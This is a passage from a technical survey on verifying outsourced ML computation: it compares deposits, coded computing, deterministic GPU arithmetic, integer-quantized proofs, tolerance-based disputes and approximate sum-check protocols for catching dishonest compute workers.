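- It must pay the committee that finds a worker guilty. Ten members who each spend an eighth of a cent need a penalty of more than 2.5 cents.

The deposit therefore has to be more than $2, mostly to make challenges worthwhile. If audits alone supplied the 5%, they would cost users about 0.06 cents per job, half the price of running the job. A lazy committee member can still collect the fee by approving the answer without checking it. Yao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most of the committee is honest, so the verifier's dilemma remains unresolved and now applies to the committee.

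Chan and colleagues suggest making the worker produce a validity proof for about 1% of jobs, chosen at random after the worker has committed to its answers. At Sable's price, this would also add about 0.06 cents per job. It catches less fraud than a 5% audit for the same money, but it needs no honest committee. Chan and colleagues' algorithm applies the 1% to batches and checks only one job from the chosen batch. With 100 jobs per batch, the chance of checking any particular job falls to one in 10,000.

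Both schemes need much larger deposits when a wrong answer earns the worker money from another source. Chan and colleagues require (1 − P)·B < P·S, where P is the probability of detection, B is the gain and S is the penalty. If a false reply would earn the worker $10,000, the penalty has to exceed $190,000 at a detection rate of 5%, and $990,000 at 1%. Yao and colleagues' first condition covers only the savings on computation. For targeted attacks, they argue that finding a false result within the allowed rounding error costs more than the job pays, but this does not help if the false result is worth $10,000.

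With attention challenges, the watchers' deposits matter most. Each watcher needs to deposit more than C/p, which is $1.25 in the running example with p at 0.1%. If this gets every job checked, P is close to 1 and the worker's own deposit can be small.

Designers may have to set deposits higher for other reasons. By default, Newton takes only 10% of an operator's deposit for an offence, so the deposit has to be ten times the intended penalty. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives 200 WETH (each worth one ether) as an example of a suitable bond for posting claims. If posting were free, anyone could post conflicting claims and extend the withdrawal delay from 7 days to 14.

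A long window also requires a larger deposit, because a worker may have many unsettled jobs at once. One GPU can answer about 325,000 requests like the running example in seven days. A worker that used the smaller model for all of them would save about $300 before the first window closed, so a single $2 deposit would not deter it unless the coordinator also held back the worker's pay. With a ten-minute window, the worker would have about 320 unsettled jobs and would save 30 cents.

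## How coded computing corrects wrong answers

A client can do without proofs, watchers and deposits if it hires more workers than the job needs and compares their results. The simplest method is to give several workers the same task and take a majority vote, which requires 2A + 1 workers to tolerate A adversarial ones. If rounding makes honest results differ slightly, the client can take the median, which always lies within the range of the honest results if more than half of the workers are honest. Similar rules exist for combining gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note that these rules also generally fail when honest workers are in the minority.

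Repetition requires many extra computations when a job has many parts. Suppose a client wants to apply the same function to 100 blocks of data, one block per worker, and expects up to ten adversarial workers. All ten might receive the same block, so the client needs 21 copies of every block, or 2,100 computations. Coded computing mixes the blocks before sending them out, so each result carries information about all 100. If the function is quadratic, 219 computations are enough.

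### Reed–Solomon codes

Sable uses a Reed–Solomon code to commit to a model's weights, but such codes are normally used to correct errors. Suppose a client wants to store the numbers 3 and 5 on five machines that it doesn't trust. It draws the line u(z) = 3 + 2z, which has the value 3 at z = 0 and 5 at z = 1. It then gives the machines the values at z = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which are 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15.

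Any two correct values determine the line, so the client can recover both numbers even if three machines fail. If one machine returns a wrong value, the client can tell which value is wrong because the other four still lie on one line, while any other line passes through at most two of the five points.

The client stores K numbers in a polynomial of degree below K, and any K correct values determine the polynomial. The recovery threshold is the number of correct results a decoder needs.

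The same code works for linear computations, such as multiplying every block by a fixed matrix. Mixing the blocks before or after the multiplication gives the same result, so the workers' results lie on a polynomial of the same degree as before, and the recovery threshold is still K.

### Lagrange coded computing

Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Lagrange Coded Computing*, extended this idea from linear functions to all polynomials. Let X₁ to X_K be the blocks and f a polynomial of degree d. The scheme has four steps:

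1. The client assigns a point βⱼ to each block and constructs the polynomial u of degree at most K − 1 that passes through all the blocks, so that u(βⱼ) = Xⱼ. Lagrange's formula gives u(z) = Σⱼ Xⱼ·Πₖ≠ⱼ (z − βₖ)/(βⱼ − βₖ). Each product equals 1 at its own block's point and 0 at the points of the other blocks.
2. The client picks another N points, α₁ to α_N, and sends worker i the coded block u(αᵢ).
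3. Each worker applies f to its coded block, just as it would to an ordinary one, and returns f(u(αᵢ)).
4. The client looks for the polynomial that fits the results, allowing for some wrong ones. This polynomial is f(u(z)), and its value at βⱼ is f(Xⱼ), the answer for block j.

If the blocks are matrices, the formula for u applies to each entry separately. The mixing doesn't depend on f, so a client can encode a dataset once and use it for many computations.

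In this example, the blocks are 3 and 5 and the function is f(x) = x². With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, Lagrange's formula gives the same line as before, u(z) = 3 + 2z. The table shows what five workers receive, and what they return if all are honest, if one lies, and if two lie.

| Worker's point z | Coded block | Correct result | One liar | Two liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
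| 4 | 11 | 121 | 100 | 121 |
| 5 | 13 | 169 | 169 | 175 |
| 6 | 15 | 225 | 225 | 237 |

The correct results lie on the quadratic (3 + 2z)² = 9 + 12z + 4z², which equals 3² = 9 at z = 0 and 5² = 25 at z = 1. Three correct results determine a quadratic, so if no worker returns a wrong result, the client needs results from only three of the five workers, and any three will do.

In the column with one liar, the worker at z = 4 sends 100. With so few workers, the client could try every group of four results until it found one that fits a quadratic. For larger numbers of workers it can use the Berlekamp–Welch method, which finds the errors by solving linear equations. Let e be the unknown position of the wrong result, and let y be the result received at point z. The client looks for a cubic polynomial Q such that

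Q(z) = y·(z − e)

at all five points. This gives five equations for five unknowns, namely e and the four coefficients of Q. At the wrong position both sides are zero, so it doesn't matter what the liar sent. The solution is e = 4 and Q(z) = 4z³ − 4z² − 39z − 36, and dividing Q by z − 4 gives 4z² + 12z + 9, the correct quadratic.

In the last column, two workers send 175 and 237. The quadratic 15 + 7z + 5z² fits all five results except the one at z = 4, where it gives 123 but the honest worker sent 121. The decoder therefore marks the honest result as wrong and returns 15 and 27 instead of 9 and 25.

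The attack takes little effort. The liars computed their own results correctly and then added (z − 2)(z − 3), which is 6 at z = 5 and 12 at z = 6. Because this term is zero at z = 2 and z = 3, the false quadratic passes through the honest results there. The liars needed to know which points the client used, but not the original blocks or the other workers' results.

A more cautious client could require all five results to fit one quadratic. It would detect this attack but be left without an answer, and a single dishonest worker could cause the same failure every time.

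### How many honest workers a code needs

Three of the five workers in the last column were honest, so an honest majority isn't enough for this code. The number of honest workers required depends on the degree of f(u(z)), which is at most (K − 1)d because u has degree at most K − 1 and f has degree d. Two different polynomials of degree at most (K − 1)d agree at no more than (K − 1)d points.

Suppose that S of the N workers are stragglers, which answer late or never, and that A workers are adversarial. The client receives N − S results, and at least N − S − A of them fit the true polynomial. A false polynomial can fit the A wrong results and at most (K − 1)d correct ones. The true polynomial is therefore certain to fit more results than any other if N − S − A > A + (K − 1)d. Since these are whole numbers, this is the same as

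N ≥ (K − 1)d + S + 2A + 1.

If every worker returns a correct result on time, the client needs only the recovery threshold of (K − 1)d + 1 workers. Each straggler adds one worker to this requirement, because the client knows which result is missing and only has to replace it. Each worker that returns a wrong result adds two, one to help identify the error and one to replace the result. The scheme by Yu and colleagues can also hide the data from groups of colluding workers by mixing in random blocks, but this requires more workers.

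Akbari Nodehi and colleagues write the same condition in terms of honest and adversarial workers. The last column of this table gives the numbers for 100 blocks and ten adversarial workers, with a quadratic function for the Lagrange code.

| Method | Honest workers needed against T adversarial ones | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | T + 1 for each block | 11 for each block |
| Reed–Solomon code, linear function | T + K | 110 |
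| Lagrange code, degree d | T + (K − 1)d + 1 | 209 |

The two codes need far fewer computations than repetition, but they tolerate a smaller share of adversarial workers. The Lagrange code in the example uses 219 workers, of whom fewer than 5% may be adversarial. To tolerate 40%, the client would need 995 workers for its 100 blocks. The scorecard's "yes" for low overhead applies to each worker, which runs its task once and produces no proof. The client still pays for the extra workers. Even if every worker is honest and on time, evaluating a quadratic function on 100 blocks takes 199 computations.

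Yu and colleagues prove that no other linear way of mixing the blocks needs fewer workers for functions that are linear in each of several inputs, such as the product of two matrices, unless the degree is high compared with the number of faults. Repetition needs K(S + 2A + 1) workers, which is (K − 1)(S + 2A + 1 − d) more than the Lagrange code needs. Coding therefore saves workers only if the degree d is less than S + 2A + 1, the number of copies of each block that repetition uses. Guarding against one worker that returns wrong answers takes three copies of each block, so in that case a code saves workers only for functions of degree one or two.

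### Not waiting for stragglers

Research on coded computing has focused more on speed than on security. A client that splits a job without redundancy has to wait for its slowest worker. Yu and colleagues cite measurements in which a small fraction of the servers in a cluster were five to eight times slower than average. *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (2026) cites slowdowns of up to five times on Amazon's cloud.

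Yu and colleagues measured the speedup by training a linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to data, on 40 small Amazon machines for 100 rounds. One test relied on delays that occurred naturally. In the other two, each worker had a 5% chance of a half-second delay in each round, so at least one of the 40 would be late in 87% of rounds. Across the three tests, Lagrange coding was 6.79 to 13.43 times as fast as splitting the job without a code.

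The gradient of a linear regression is a quadratic function of the data, so the recovery threshold is low. If every worker stores and processes ten times its share, the client can group the data into four blocks and needs only seven of the 40 results. The code helps here because the client would otherwise spend so much time waiting. This case also favours the code because the client encodes the data once and uses the encoded data in all 100 rounds.

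The workers make no proof and the client doesn't have to wait for objections, so the answer is final as soon as the client decodes it, even if it is wrong. The client that received 15 and 27 can't tell that more than one worker lied, and an honest worker has no later chance to object.

### Why neural networks don't fit

Lagrange coding needs a polynomial of low degree, and a neural network isn't a polynomial because of its softmax and activation functions. A designer could replace these functions with polynomials, but the degrees multiply from layer to layer. If each of the 64 layers in the running example only squared its input, the whole model would have degree 2⁶⁴, and coding just two prompts together would require more than 18 quintillion workers.

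Using a finite field doesn't solve the problem either. Every function of one number in a field with p elements is a polynomial, but its degree can be as high as p − 1. With Sable's prime, the recovery threshold for two blocks could then be more than two billion.

The same difficulty arises with ordinary programs. *Breaking Blockchain's Communication Barrier with Coded Computation* (Wang and Raviv, 2022) uses a Lagrange code to spread the work of checking transactions over a blockchain's computers. Checking a transaction involves signatures and hashes, and the standard schemes would give the polynomial too high a degree, so the paper replaces them with cryptography built from low-degree polynomials in several variables. A client can't redesign a language model so easily, because it wants the results of that particular model.

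In *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026) consider it infeasible to approximate a deep network with a single polynomial at acceptable accuracy. Polynomial approximations have worked for simpler functions, such as the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) in logistic regression. For deep networks, researchers have tried coding only the linear steps, accepting approximate answers, or coding the gradients instead of the data during training.

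### Coding one layer at a time

The linear part of a layer has degree one, so a client can code each layer separately and compute the other steps itself. *CoCoI* (Liu, Huang and Tang, 2025) did this for image-recognition networks, using ten Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers) as workers and an eleventh as the client. For each large convolutional layer, the client splits the input into k pieces, mixes them into ten coded pieces, and recovers the layer's output from the first k results the workers return. It then applies the activation function and starts on the next layer.

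This suits convolutional networks because the convolutions take more than 99% of the running time on a single Raspberry Pi. Mixing and decoding took only about 2% to 9% of the time for each layer. Compared with splitting the work without a code, CoCoI reduced the total time by up to 20.2% when Liu and colleagues added random transmission delays, and by up to 34.2% when workers failed. With no failures or added delays, it was slightly slower, because each worker processes 1/k of the layer instead of 1/10, and this extra work is wasted if all ten workers answer promptly.

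A larger k makes each piece smaller but leaves fewer spare workers. With ten workers and k = 8, for example, the client can lose two results, and each worker does 25% more work than it would without coding. The same code could in principle correct one wrong result if the client waited for all ten results, but Liu and colleagues tested only delays and failures.

This approach requires a lot of communication for a large language model. Each transformer layer has at least four rounds of multiplication by weights, separated by nonlinear steps. In the running example, one matrix of activations for all 4,096 tokens takes about 42 megabytes at 16 bits per number. With four rounds in each of 64 layers, the client would have to send at least 10.7 gigabytes, even before adding redundancy. This would take almost half an hour on a 50-megabit-per-second connection, while one GPU finishes the whole job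 in 1.86 seconds. The client would also have to compute the attention scores and activation functions itself, so the method is of little use on a phone.

### Blending inputs and accepting an approximation

Moradi and colleagues avoid the recovery threshold by accepting an approximate answer. The client fits a smooth curve through its inputs, such as a batch of images, and sends each worker a different point on the curve. Each point is a blend of the images, and the worker runs the unmodified network on it. If the network's output changes smoothly along the curve, the client can fit another smooth curve through the results and estimate the outputs for the original images.

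One test compared the approximate method with the Lagrange code, which is exact. The client had five inputs, a polynomial of degree three and 20 workers, so the Lagrange code's recovery threshold was 4·3 + 1 = 13 results. With 13 or more results, the Lagrange code made no error, while the approximate method had a mean squared error of about a thousandth. With fewer than 13, the Lagrange code's error rose sharply, but the approximate method still gave accurate estimates.

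Moradi and colleagues also tested the method on ViT-B/16, a network with about 80 million parameters that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They simulated the workers on a single GPU, so the test measured accuracy but not the time saved in a real cluster. A language model would pose a further problem, because the client can't blend words and would have to blend the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

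These tests involved only stragglers. The companion paper on adversarial workers, *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026), makes the second curve smoother, so it follows individual wrong results less closely. The client doesn't try to identify which workers are adversarial. With q adversarial workers out of N, the mean squared error is at most proportional to (q/N)^(6/5), provided wrong results stay within a known range. If q stays at ten while N grows from 100 to 1,000, this bound shrinks by a factor of about 16.

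If the share of adversarial workers stays at 10%, the bound doesn't shrink as workers are added. The paper also proves that no smoothness setting can make this decoder's worst-case error vanish when that share is fixed. Adding workers therefore helps only if the number of adversarial workers grows more slowly than the total, which a client can't assume in a network open to Sybil attacks.

### Gradient coding

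In training, the client can apply a code to the workers' gradients instead of the data. The gradient for a whole dataset is the sum of the gradients for its parts, whatever the model looks like, so the polynomial restriction disappears. Suppose the data have three parts with gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃. Each of three workers computes two of them and sends one combination:

- Worker 1 sends ½g₁ + g₂.
- Worker 2 sends g₂ − g₃.
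- Worker 3 sends ½g₁ + g₃.

The client can get g₁ + g₂ + g₃ from any two of these messages. It can add messages 1 and 3, subtract message 2 from twice message 1, or add message 2 to twice message 3. In general, a row of numbers gives the weight of each partial gradient in a worker's message. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) states that tolerating s stragglers among n workers requires the rows of any n − s workers to combine into a row of ones.

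Each worker in the example does twice as much work as it would without a code. To tolerate s stragglers, each worker has to process s + 1 parts of the data. Correcting wrong answers takes more work. Yu and colleagues point out that a code applied to gradients, as in DRACO, has to repeat all the work 2A + 1 times to correct wrong answers from A workers, while Lagrange coding needs only 2A additional workers. Gradient coding therefore saves little over plain repetition.

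Gradient coding may not save time either. In *Pipelined Gradient Coding*, Su and Li (2026) trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, on 12 Google Cloud machines with no artificial delays. Gradient coding took longer per step than ordinary distributed training in every setting they tried, and the gap widened as they raised the number of stragglers it could tolerate. The natural stragglers weren't slow or frequent enough for the time saved by not waiting for them to make up for the extra computation. Gradient coding was also slower than Lagrange coding in Yu and colleagues' regression tests, by a factor of 2.36 to 4.29.

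Su and Li address this by having each worker process only one part of the data per step and fill in the rest of its message with gradients from earlier steps. This brought the time per step close to that of training without coding, and training needed up to 54.85% fewer steps to reach the same loss. The result is no longer exact, because some gradients are out of date.

The first version of one variant didn't converge. Its decoder recovered a gradient by, for example, doubling the new copy and subtracting the old one. This is harmless if the copies are identical, but otherwise it magnifies the difference between them. In a test with 12 workers, the decoder's multipliers reached 7,500. Su and Li fixed this by giving every message the same weight and accepting a sum that is correct only on average.

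### How large the tested models were

Experiments on coded computing have used much smaller models than experiments on proofs. VGG16, the largest network in the table, is less than 1/200 the size of the 32-billion-parameter model in the running example.

| Method | Task | Largest model | Workers | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange coding | training | linear regression with 7,000 weights | 40 cloud machines | stragglers |
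| CoCoI | inference | VGG16 (about 138 million parameters) | 10 Raspberry Pis | stragglers and failures |
| Pipelined gradient coding | training | ResNet-18 (about 11 million) | 12 cloud machines | stragglers |
| Blended inputs | inference | ViT-B/16 (about 80 million) | simulated on one GPU | stragglers |
| Blended inputs with a smoother decoder | inference | LeNet-5 (about 60,000) | not stated | wrong results |

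Only the tests with LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, included adversarial workers. Each one reported full confidence in a randomly chosen wrong digit. They had the points on the curve closest to the original images, where they could do the most damage. As the total number of workers grew, the error still fell at least as fast as the theory predicts. But the number of adversarial workers always grew more slowly than the total, as the theory requires.

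## How each method handles rounding and approximate results

Honest workers with different GPUs return slightly different numbers, so comparing hashes of their results can wrongly flag one of them as cheating. Proofs avoid this problem only by verifying an integer version of the model, while most services run the original floating-point model.

Even a single setup can give different results for the same input. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeat runs of a fixed model on the same input produced different tokens from the first run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traced most such differences to changes in running conditions. Ordinary serving software returned identical bits whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size all matched. Genuine randomness appeared only in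 some programs for compressed weights, which let GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

A designer who can't rely on matching setups can make the computation exact, accept results within a tolerance, or have the client combine many results to limit the effect of small errors.

### Fixing the order of additions

RepOps, the library Verde uses, keeps floating-point arithmetic but makes every GPU do it in the same order. It computes different entries of a matrix product in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. Honest workers therefore get identical bits, so Verde can compare hashes of their results.

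The fixed order leaves part of the GPU idle. Arun and colleagues put the overhead at under 30% for products of matrices with more than 1,024 rows and columns, but their detailed measurements are higher, at about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. Matrices of 256 by 256 took about three times as long as usual. The overhead for whole models depends heavily on the GPU:

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
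|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

These figures compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU, the only setting the tested version supported. Most services use 16 bits or fewer. At 32 bits, the model in the running example would take up about 128 gigabytes, more than any GPU in the table holds. Gensyn's current service accepts models of up to 72 billion parameters, so at least the size limit no longer applies.

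Newer software reduces the overhead. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents programs that read 16-bit weights, convert them to 32 bits inside the processor, and add numbers in an order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. Linear-layer outputs were identical on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with the best earlier method.

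Removing only the effect of batch size is easier, but it helps only workers whose GPUs and software already match. Cankaya says Thinking Machines' programs for this reduce throughput by about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a loss of 61.5% for the first version and 34.35% for a later one.

Cankaya leaves the worker's software unchanged and makes the checker imitate it. Its CPU-only emulator reproduced every bit of the results of four Nvidia GPU models, including one full pass through the language model Qwen3-4B. The emulator had to copy the chips' quirks exactly, for example by using a 4-gigabyte table of the exponentials that one instruction returns. A worker would only have to report its setup once and its batch size with each pass. In a dispute, a judge without a GPU could then check a single operation bit for bit. Challengers would also have to imitate the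 worker's setup, because their own GPUs could still give different results.

### Replacing the model with integers

Fixing the order of operations doesn't help with a proof, because proof systems are still slow at floating-point arithmetic. Sable instead replaces the model with an integer version. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, so every GPU gets the same result without special scheduling.

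Before each matrix product, Sable's worker divides a row of larger numbers by the smallest power of two that brings them between −127 and 127, then rounds the results. For example, the worker divides the row (300, −1000, 45) by 8 and rounds it to (38, −125, 6). When the worker later undoes the scaling, the 45 has become 48. Every such step has only one permitted result, so all honest workers make the same errors, but the errors still change the model's behaviour.

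Solberg measured these changes on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Agreement is the share of positions at which the integer version and the 16-bit original rank the same token first.

| Model | Agreement | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, 16-bit and integer | GSM8K, 16-bit and integer |
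|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

The integer versions score 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. Services often accept a similar but smaller loss when they serve models with 8-bit numbers. An ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original at 95.5% of positions, and its perplexity was 0.7% higher.

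Part of the accuracy loss on GSM8K came from a change in answer style. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers by reasoning aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and these answers were wrong more often.

The 8-bit queries and keys, which determine how much each token attends to the others, account for a large part of the perplexity gap. Giving them 12 bits would remove 37% of the gap on Qwen2.5-32B but require the longer proofs described earlier. On the Qwen3 models, Solberg divided the available precision between queries and keys more carefully, which removed 23% of the gap for one model and 53% for the other without any extra proving work.

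An operator who will later prove the integer model's output has to serve that model, because the 16-bit model's output doesn't always match. If each token in the running example matched independently with a probability of 86.3%, only about 9% of 16-token replies would match completely. Solberg's program for serving the integer model generates text slightly faster than an established 8-bit server when handling one request at a time (27.5 tokens a second against 25.3). With 32 requests at once, it reaches 79% of the other server's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts.

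FlashProve has the same limitation. According to Solberg, its integer version and the 16-bit model rank different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

A proof for the integer version of a model is enough for a client that agreed to that version, because the client gets exactly that model and can look up its benchmark scores in advance. The proof does not help a client that wants to audit an existing floating-point service.

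### A tolerance for every operation

TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, leaves the floating-point computation unchanged. It splits a network into operators, such as matrix products and softmax, and sets limits on how far two honest results for the same operator may differ. It derives one limit from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and another from measurements.

Under those rules, each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴. When a GPU adds n numbers one after another, the errors build up, and the computed sum ŝ can differ from the exact sum s by at most

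|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γₖ = ku/(1 − ku).

For a sum of 5,120 terms, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, γ is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. This worst case assumes that every rounding error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the factor is about 4u√k, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, with a probability of at least 99.93%. TAO uses this probabilistic bound and applies it to each operator separately, because bounds accumulated over a whole network would be too loose to be useful.

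The differences that occur in practice are even smaller. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared the results for every operator. They recorded the distribution of differences, took the largest value at each percentile, and tripled these values as a safety margin.

Checking the whole distribution of differences prevents a worker from shifting every output by the maximum allowed. If an operator's limits are 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the median difference and 10⁻⁴ for the largest, a worker that shifts every output by 10⁻⁵ stays within the limit for the largest difference but exceeds the limit for the median. For language models, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

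A dispute begins when a challenger reruns the job and finds a result outside the measured limits. The worker divides the graph of operators into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first whose output is outside its limits. They then repeat the process on that part until one operator remains. The challenger skips every part that stays within its limits, so a small difference in an earlier part doesn't lead it to the wrong operator.

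What happens next depends on the size of the difference:

- If it exceeds the theoretical bound, the worker has to prove that its output lies within the bound of a reference result. A worker that can't do so loses.
- If it lies between the measured limit and the theoretical bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes.

The tighter check therefore relies on an honest majority in the committee. Without one, TAO can still catch a worker that used a much smaller model, because the smaller model's results usually lie far outside the theoretical bound. It can't reliably catch a worker that keeps its results between the tighter limit and the theoretical bound.

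TAO adds little work when nobody objects. Its settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%, but the baseline used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the formats most services use. In a dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a normal pass. The search took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the graph, and about three when it was split into 12 or more parts each time.

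Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system. The attacker knew the model, the input and all the limits, and used gradients to find small changes to the intermediate results that would change the output to a chosen wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rate across five groups of targets.

| Limit | ResNet-152 (images) | BERT-large (text classification) | Qwen3-8B (next token) |
|---|---|---|---|
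| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The zeros in the first row did not change when Yao and colleagues made the measured limits three times looser, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. But the test favoured the defence because the attacker had to aim for a random target. Even the group of targets closest to winning contained a fifth of the vocabulary, or about 30,000 tokens, so the target would rarely have been the runner-up, the easiest token to promote.

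Attacks that failed under the measured limits still narrowed the gap between the two tokens' scores by an average of 0.77 in that group. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.77 means the runner-up is 46% as likely as the leading token. If the runner-up is at least that likely, a worker might be able to swap the two tokens without detection. If the tokens are "yes" and "no", the swap could decide a payment.

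Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. This leaves the worker less choice, but two honest workers can still disagree about whether two scores are close enough for the rule to apply.

The measured limits may not cover the differences that a new GPU or software version produces, so an honest worker could face a dispute. Operators would have to measure each new configuration before allowing it.

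### Proofs that allow small errors

A proof system could also work with approximate numbers directly. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025; presented at Eurocrypt 2026) adapts the sum-check protocol to do this. In each round, the client checks that two numbers are close instead of equal, and neither side has to convert the computation into a finite field.

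When the check allows a tolerance, a cheating worker can gradually shrink its error until it falls below that tolerance. In the exact protocol, the worker has to rely on one lucky draw.

The true value of the earlier dot product is 19. A worker that claims 19.5 needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 19.5. It can add ¼(2X − 1)² to the correct polynomial, 8 + 7X − 4X². The added term equals ¼ at both 0 and 1 but is smaller in between. If the client draws its random number between 0 and 1, the added term is at most 1/16 half the time. When it is, the error falls from 1/2 to 1/16 or less in one round, and the worker can do the same in the next.

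If an error shrank eightfold in each round, it would shrink by a factor of 2^60 over the 20 rounds of a million-term sum. A 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 bits of precision, so the client and worker need enough extra precision to detect the error after it has shrunk.

Bitan and colleagues bound the total shrinkage with results from approximation theory, which limit how often a polynomial that is large somewhere can be tiny at a random point. For real numbers, the smallest error the client can reliably detect grows exponentially with the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomial. Choosing complex numbers on the unit circle instead slows the shrinkage.

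Gradual cheating is a bigger problem under the Fiat–Shamir transform because the worker can retry each round in private. Over the complex numbers, a protocol with r rounds and overall error ε has an error of about ε^(2/r) per round. A 20-round protocol would therefore need an overall error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to bring the error per round down to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Das and colleagues extended the method from single sums to whole circuits by adapting GKR. They set two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. If the claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact result, the client always accepts an honest worker's proof. If it is more than Δ away, the client rejects it with high probability, whatever the worker does. Neither guarantee applies between the thresholds, so the client may reject an honest worker's slightly inaccurate answer or accept a false one.

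Ordinary GKR merges its two claims about a layer at a random point, which generally lies off the unit circle, where the error bounds don't hold. Das and colleagues instead combine the claims with a random weight on the circle, which leaves the points of both claims unchanged.

They also choose the tolerances in reverse order, starting from the input. Suppose a worker can shrink an error by a factor of at most 1,000 at each layer, and the client can detect an error of 10⁻³⁰ at the input. In a five-layer circuit, the client can then detect any output error above 10⁻¹⁵. With ten layers, it can detect only errors above 1, unless both sides compute with more digits.

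The number of bits of precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, so the ratio Δ/Δ₀ can grow exponentially with depth. Circuits for language models are very deep. Adding 5,120 numbers two at a time takes 13 levels, and each of the 64 layers in the running example has at least four matrix products in sequence, which makes more than 3,300 levels. Ignoring its unspecified constant factor, the main term of the bound is almost three million bits for a circuit of this size. A better analysis might show that far fewer bits are enough, but the current theorem doesn't give a practical proof for such a model. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so softmax would need a separate approximation.

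### Proving a sample of the floating-point run

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines an exact proof system with tolerances like those in TAO. The worker runs its normal floating-point software, records the intermediate results and commits to the record. It then proves that a random sample of steps is correct within rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of that step, so rounding errors don't accumulate across layers. Unlike TAO's tighter check, this method needs no committee.

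Sampling keeps the proof manageable, but by default a worker can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. The proof covers three groups of 105 samples. If half of the computation is wrong, all 105 samples in a group miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a worker that retries 2⁶⁴ times has only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. Lowering the permitted share of errors to 10% raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

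This suits a client that worries the worker will substitute a cheaper model, because doing so changes almost every step. Song explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after an otherwise honest run, but such a change could be enough to redirect a payment.

The tolerance can also let a worker skip computation undetected. Song estimated how much computation a worker running Qwen3-4B could avoid by ignoring parts of a text that receive almost no attention. For texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the estimate was 34% to 55% if the proof checks only the outputs of the attention step. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the worker knows in advance which parts it can ignore.

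In tests on five models, all of the roughly 3.8 million honest blocks and rows stayed within the rounding limits. But proofs are still slow. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the model in the running example, took 450 seconds on a GPU in a mode with a weaker security target.

### Decoding with real numbers

Coded computing has a rounding problem of its own, because a decoder can magnify small errors. In the earlier example with five workers, the results at z = 2, 3 and 4 were 49, 81 and 121, and the answer for the second block was the value at z = 1. The decoder can calculate it as

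3·49 − 3·81 + 121 = 25.

If each result is off by 0.01, the answer can be off by 0.07, because the absolute values of the three multipliers add up to 7. For m results at consecutive whole numbers next to the point the client wants, this total is 2ᵐ − 1. The quadratic job with 100 blocks needed 199 results, which would magnify errors by up to about 8 × 10⁵⁹ times. Even with 53 results, a 64-bit floating-point calculation could lose every digit.

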